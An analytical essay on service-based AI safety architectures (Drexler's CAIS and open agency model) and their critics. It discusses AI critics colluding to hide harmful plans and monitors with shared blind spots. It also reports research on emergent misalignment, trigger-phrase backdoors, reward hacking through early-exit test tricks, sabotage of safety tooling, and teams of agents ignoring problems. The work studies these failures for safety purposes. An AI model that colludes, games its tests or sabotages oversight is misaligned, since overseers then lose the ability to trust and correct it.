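This is convincing for an agent with a fixed utility function, which is the kind Drexler had in mind, but less so for a general model that follows instructions. Its developers train it to do what a request sensibly means, whether the request is about X-rays or bandages, instead of writing down a goal for each task. If that works, they have aligned one model for thousands of tasks, whereas the developers of a thousand separate services have to get a thousand targets right. However, if the training fails, the model may be misaligned on all of its tasks at once.

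Good targets for each service don't guarantee a good result for the whole, either. One hospital service might discharge patients as early as is safe on average, while another fills every free bed. Both could meet their targets while a few patients who need another night are sent home, because neither service was designed to identify them. Drexler accepts that services can interact badly, and warned in 2019 that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He said researchers needed to study how to avoid it.

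### A structure borrowed from organisations

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler proposes dividing large and risky jobs the way big organisations do, with separate roles for proposing plans, choosing among them, carrying them out and overseeing the work.

Suppose a city wants a new water-treatment plant. Several AI models compete to propose designs and find faults in each other's. The city's engineers choose a design, with advice from other AI systems that look for problems and explain the trade-offs. Specialised agents then each carry out one part of the work, such as ordering pumps or scheduling crews, with a budget and a deadline. Separate systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with regulations, and report to the engineers, who revise the plan when something goes wrong.

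The 2019 report describes the design stage in more detail. One system turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description, and another turns that into technical specifications. A third repeatedly proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results. None of these systems has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler compares this structure with a unitary agent. Like Shah, he points out that people can change a planning model's goal by changing the request. The system that orders pumps also has little reason to gather power, because it has a fixed budget and finishes when the pumps arrive. People may get only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent, but they can keep correcting an organisation. Drexler aims to do important work with AI systems that "usually do approximately what humans intend",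 which is a much lower standard than an agent would have to meet if nobody could stop it.

Drexler thinks people can keep choosing the plans themselves because strategy usually leaves them time to do so. He grants that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. But a strategy made slowly can still provide for fast action. For example, American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, Drexler suggests, a leader could quickly choose by instinct from a menu of excellent options. This suggestion is rather weak, because a leader who chooses that quickly has left most of the decision to whatever wrote the menu.

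Ngo doubts that people will stay in charge. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that a company has no reason to keep its chief executive once the executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or how another AI carries it out. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

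Shah expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time, much as a driver follows Google Maps but checks that it hasn't chosen a closed road. Ngo answered that such a person would only be standing by to stop the AI, so the AI would be like a chief executive and the people like a board of directors. Boards do sometimes dismiss chief executives, but they also depend on them for most of what they know about the company. Drexler's structure would give the people other advisers.

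### Whether the critics would collude

A planner might hide something harmful in a design that people can't fully understand, and Drexler relies on AI critics to find it. The usual objection is that critics clever enough to understand the design might help the planner deceive people. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and that developers can easily make it more so.

Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others did. It is also easier if it can succeed even when some of them refuse to take part. Developers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many critics, train them differently, give them opposing aims and limit communication between them. They can also use fixed copies that don't remember earlier cases, so that no critic can reward another for past cooperation. Drexler notes that developers have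 practical reasons to do most of this anyway, because varied proposals and independent criticism produce better answers.

Suppose each of ten critics has only a 20% chance of exposing a harmful plan. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Ten critics that nobody should trust individually are therefore quite useful together. But if each one also objects to 5% of sound plans, 40% of sound plans will face at least one objection, and people will have to investigate every objection. A company in a hurry might use fewer critics.

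Drexler's argument works only if the critics are different from the planner and from one another. In *The Open Agency Model* he says that large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. If a developer gives every role to copies of one model, the copies share all their training, which he says is one of the conditions that make collusion easy. General models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people oversee AI, so it is hard to keep them ignorant of their circumstances, and an agent that keeps notes between jobs can remember earlier cases. A careful developer could use models from different companies and delete the notes, but it is more convenient to use one model and keep them.

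An organisation of AI services could still go wrong even if no service deceived anyone. One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* pointed out that agents in such an organisation would be under great pressure to obtain larger budgets, even if each was mostly aligned. Another replied that logs would record any deception and that people would stop using a model they had caught lying. But the first commenter was talking about the organisation as a whole. If managers give more money to the services that argue for it most persuasively, persuasive services will spread even if none of them plans to.

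Drexler described something similar in 2019. Services stay in use by being useful, and they acquire resources by competing for customers. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", like a plant's tendency to grow towards light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent. He is right that they don't require a single agent, but people might still find it hard to shrink an economy of services that had been growing this way for years.

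### Strong parts and weak parts

Ngo's dilemma is that strong services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system. Combining weak services can bring back the safety problem, because it takes something strong to combine them. Ngo imagines an overseer that picks the right services for any new job, runs them and monitors the results. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning, and developers would probably have to train it on arbitrarily long tasks. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them, even if each of those services was bounded.

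Shah replied that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo had expected this answer, and thought the real disagreement would then be about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one. Existing systems offer some evidence for Ngo, since one general model coordinates the work in Biomni and most coding agents, although the jobs it coordinates still end.

Soares posed a harsher dilemma in *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). He expects that anyone who divides AI into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", making the services irrelevant, or leave one service with enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem. The piece consists largely of imaginary conversations with other researchers, and Soares warned that the people in them were his own versions and that he was probably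 misunderstanding some of their proposals.

Soares sees the central difficulty as the risk that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new subjects while the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but did not prevent them from inventing birth control. A service that changed in this way might no longer do the job its developers had tested it on.

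Drexler has a good answer to the first half of the dilemma, because his structure doesn't require its parts to be weak. He writes in *The Open Agency Model* that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so the planner could be superintelligent. The second half is harder for him, because a superintelligent planner may well contain the whole alignment problem. Drexler replies that people don't have to solve it in the planner. They can get useful plans from a system whose goals they can't vouch for, provided that other systems check the plans and carry them out.

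Soares calls this routing around the problem. He also thinks the approach would be too slow, because somebody else's undivided AI would end the world before people and their services could prevent it. This objection about timing would apply to almost any careful approach, including a careful attempt to align a single agent.

Whether critics can reliably check planners depends largely on how suddenly the planners improve. If the improvement is gradual, developers can plant faults in designs, see how many the critics catch, and strengthen the critics when they start to miss some. But if a planner improves enormously within a week, nobody will have tested the critics against anything like it. Soares assumes sudden improvement, so the more likely people think that is, the more his dilemma should worry them.

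Ngo later described a possibility between one agent and a set of services. In *AGIs as collectives*, each member of a group is generally intelligent, can switch roles, and might have large-scale goals of its own. A team of general models filling Drexler's four roles looks more like this than like a collection of translators. Each model can do much more than its job requires, so developers limit it through the job they assign.

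### Deference, and which services come first

Dai questioned whether being a service makes a system safe at all. He argued that if a planning service lets people correct it because its developers specifically designed it to, that deference seems much more important than the fact that it is a service.

A translator is a partial counterexample to Dai's view. Google didn't have to train its translation network to accept upgrades, because the network's job ends with the current sentence. But a service that plans a country's strategy for the next thirty years has to consider what would happen if people changed their minds, and it could treat that as an obstacle. Drexler later wrote that sensible plans always include ways of revising them, which he thinks makes correction a normal part of the process. This is true of plans that people would call sensible, but somebody still has to make the planner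 prefer those plans, so Dai is probably right about the most capable services.

Dai also worried that services that increase risk would arrive before services that reduce it. He suspected that many of the risky ones only need to solve technical problems, while many that reduce risk need broad reasoning. For example, predicting how disruptive a new technology will be is hard to learn from data, because there are few past cases and the next technology may not resemble them. Shah thought developers could add such services fairly easily, but could not really explain how when Dai asked. Dai pointed out that developers might use a general reasoner, but by then AI would already have created many risky new technologies.

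Dai concluded that a world of services might be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, while a unitary agent would be highly unsafe by default but safety research could perhaps fix that. This nearly reverses Drexler's position. Dai held this view tentatively and thought any such prediction should have very wide error bars until late in the development of AI.

General models have changed this somewhat, because they can already reason about many subjects and people use them for both attack and defence. Training still tends to favour the order Dai feared, because developers can immediately check whether a program has broken into a test computer, but not whether a forecast of social disruption is right.

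### Fifty services and their checkers

A system with many services has many chances to fail. Suppose a company runs 50 services, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure during the year, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Now give each service an independent checker that catches 90% of failures. The chance of an uncaught failure falls to 0.1% per service, and the chance of at least one among all 50 is

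1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

A second independent checker of the same quality would reduce this to about 0.5%.

But suppose that half of the failures come from blind spots the checkers share, perhaps because all of them run on the same model. The checker catches none of these and 90% of the rest, so the chance of an uncaught failure per service is

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55%

and the chance of at least one is about 24%. A second checker with the same blind spots lowers it only to 22%. The company would do much better to look for a checker that makes different mistakes, even a less accurate one.

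A single agent with, say, a 20% chance of failure isn't necessarily safer than a set of services with a 39% chance that at least one fails, because the size of a failure matters as well as its likelihood. A bad translation service does limited harm, while a bad unitary agent has every ability the company owns. Flaws shared between services make failures less likely but larger. With 50 independent services, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten billion. If all 50 instead depend on one model with a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every service fail, the chance of any failure drops from 39% to 1%, but the chance of ten or more rises to 1%. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe should prefer the independent services, even though something goes wrong with them far more often.

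Using models from different companies may not make their failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models a company would most like to use as checkers may therefore be the most likely to miss the same things. However, these were errors on test questions, and two models that get the same fact wrong wouldn't necessarily misbehave in the same way.

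### Bad habits that spread through a model

A flaw that starts in one task can also spread to others in the same model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave people.

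When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the bad behaviour didn't spread. So the original model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

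The researchers had chosen those examples to be harmful, which a company would have no reason to do. Anthropic studied a more natural case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where these tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

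After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is a problem for Drexler's argument that services have an advantage because developers can test a component separately and then reuse it in other systems. If the component is a general model, good behavior in one role may be weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

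The results also weaken his argument that training a system for a bounded task narrows what it does. Writing insecure code is a narrow task, yet training the model on it changed the model's answers about the future of humanity. This could not happen to a small network that can only translate, because it can't answer such questions. His argument therefore still holds for services with narrow abilities, but it is much weaker for a general model with a narrow job.

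Good behaviour can spread as well. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model that had become misaligned in this way. Anthropic found an even simpler way to limit the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour. When the training instructions permitted cheating in that setting, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Presumably, cheating with permission no longer taught the model to see itself as a rule-breaker.

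Sharing one model makes alignment easier because developers can correct it once for all its roles, whereas a company with 50 unrelated models would have to repeat the work 50 times. It also makes alignment riskier because a change that damages the model could affect every role, including its role as a critic.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

A team of agents may not behave well even if each agent does alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied cooperative teams whose members had each received alignment training, and found that the teams acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks.

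Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which social psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who don't help because others are present. Agents in a team checked less than an agent working alone, and they more often ignored a problem or passed it to another agent. For example, an agent that writes a payment page might leave the tester to make sure that card numbers are secure, while the tester assumes the programmer has already done so. This differs from the amplification of errors in teams, because an agent may notice the fault and still do nothing.

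Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither group chats nor having the agents criticise one another reliably made teams safer. Making a single agent the safety lead did work, as did having the team's coordinator publish a safety specification for every agent to follow. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao (2025), who studied a different kind of diffusion, also found that giving one agent authority over the outcome can help.

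The failure of mutual criticism is modest evidence against Drexler's reliance on critics, because the critics he proposes would only criticize and wouldn't also have to finish the software. The remedies that worked fit his structure fairly well, since he wants every role to have clear duties. But they also put more responsibility in one place, as a single agent does from the start.

Teams of AI agents can be more capable than single agents, as well as less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* cites 2024 research in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents.

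In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues found that groups in four simulated settings with shared resources did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Clear duties within a team would not solve this problem, which can arise even if every agent does exactly what its user wants. Suppose ten people share a computer, and an extra job is worth 5 to its owner but slows the machine, so that each of the ten loses 1. An agent that serves only the owner counts a gain of 5 − 1 = 4 and runs the job. An agent that serves all ten counts 5 − 10 = −5 and doesn't. If everyone's own agent runs one extra job, each person gains 5 from their own job and loses 10 from the slowdown caused by all ten.

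This favours one agent over many, but it doesn't favour a unitary agent in Drexler's sense. A scheduling service that divides up the computer's time could serve all ten people equally well, with no other abilities and no goal beyond the day's timetable.
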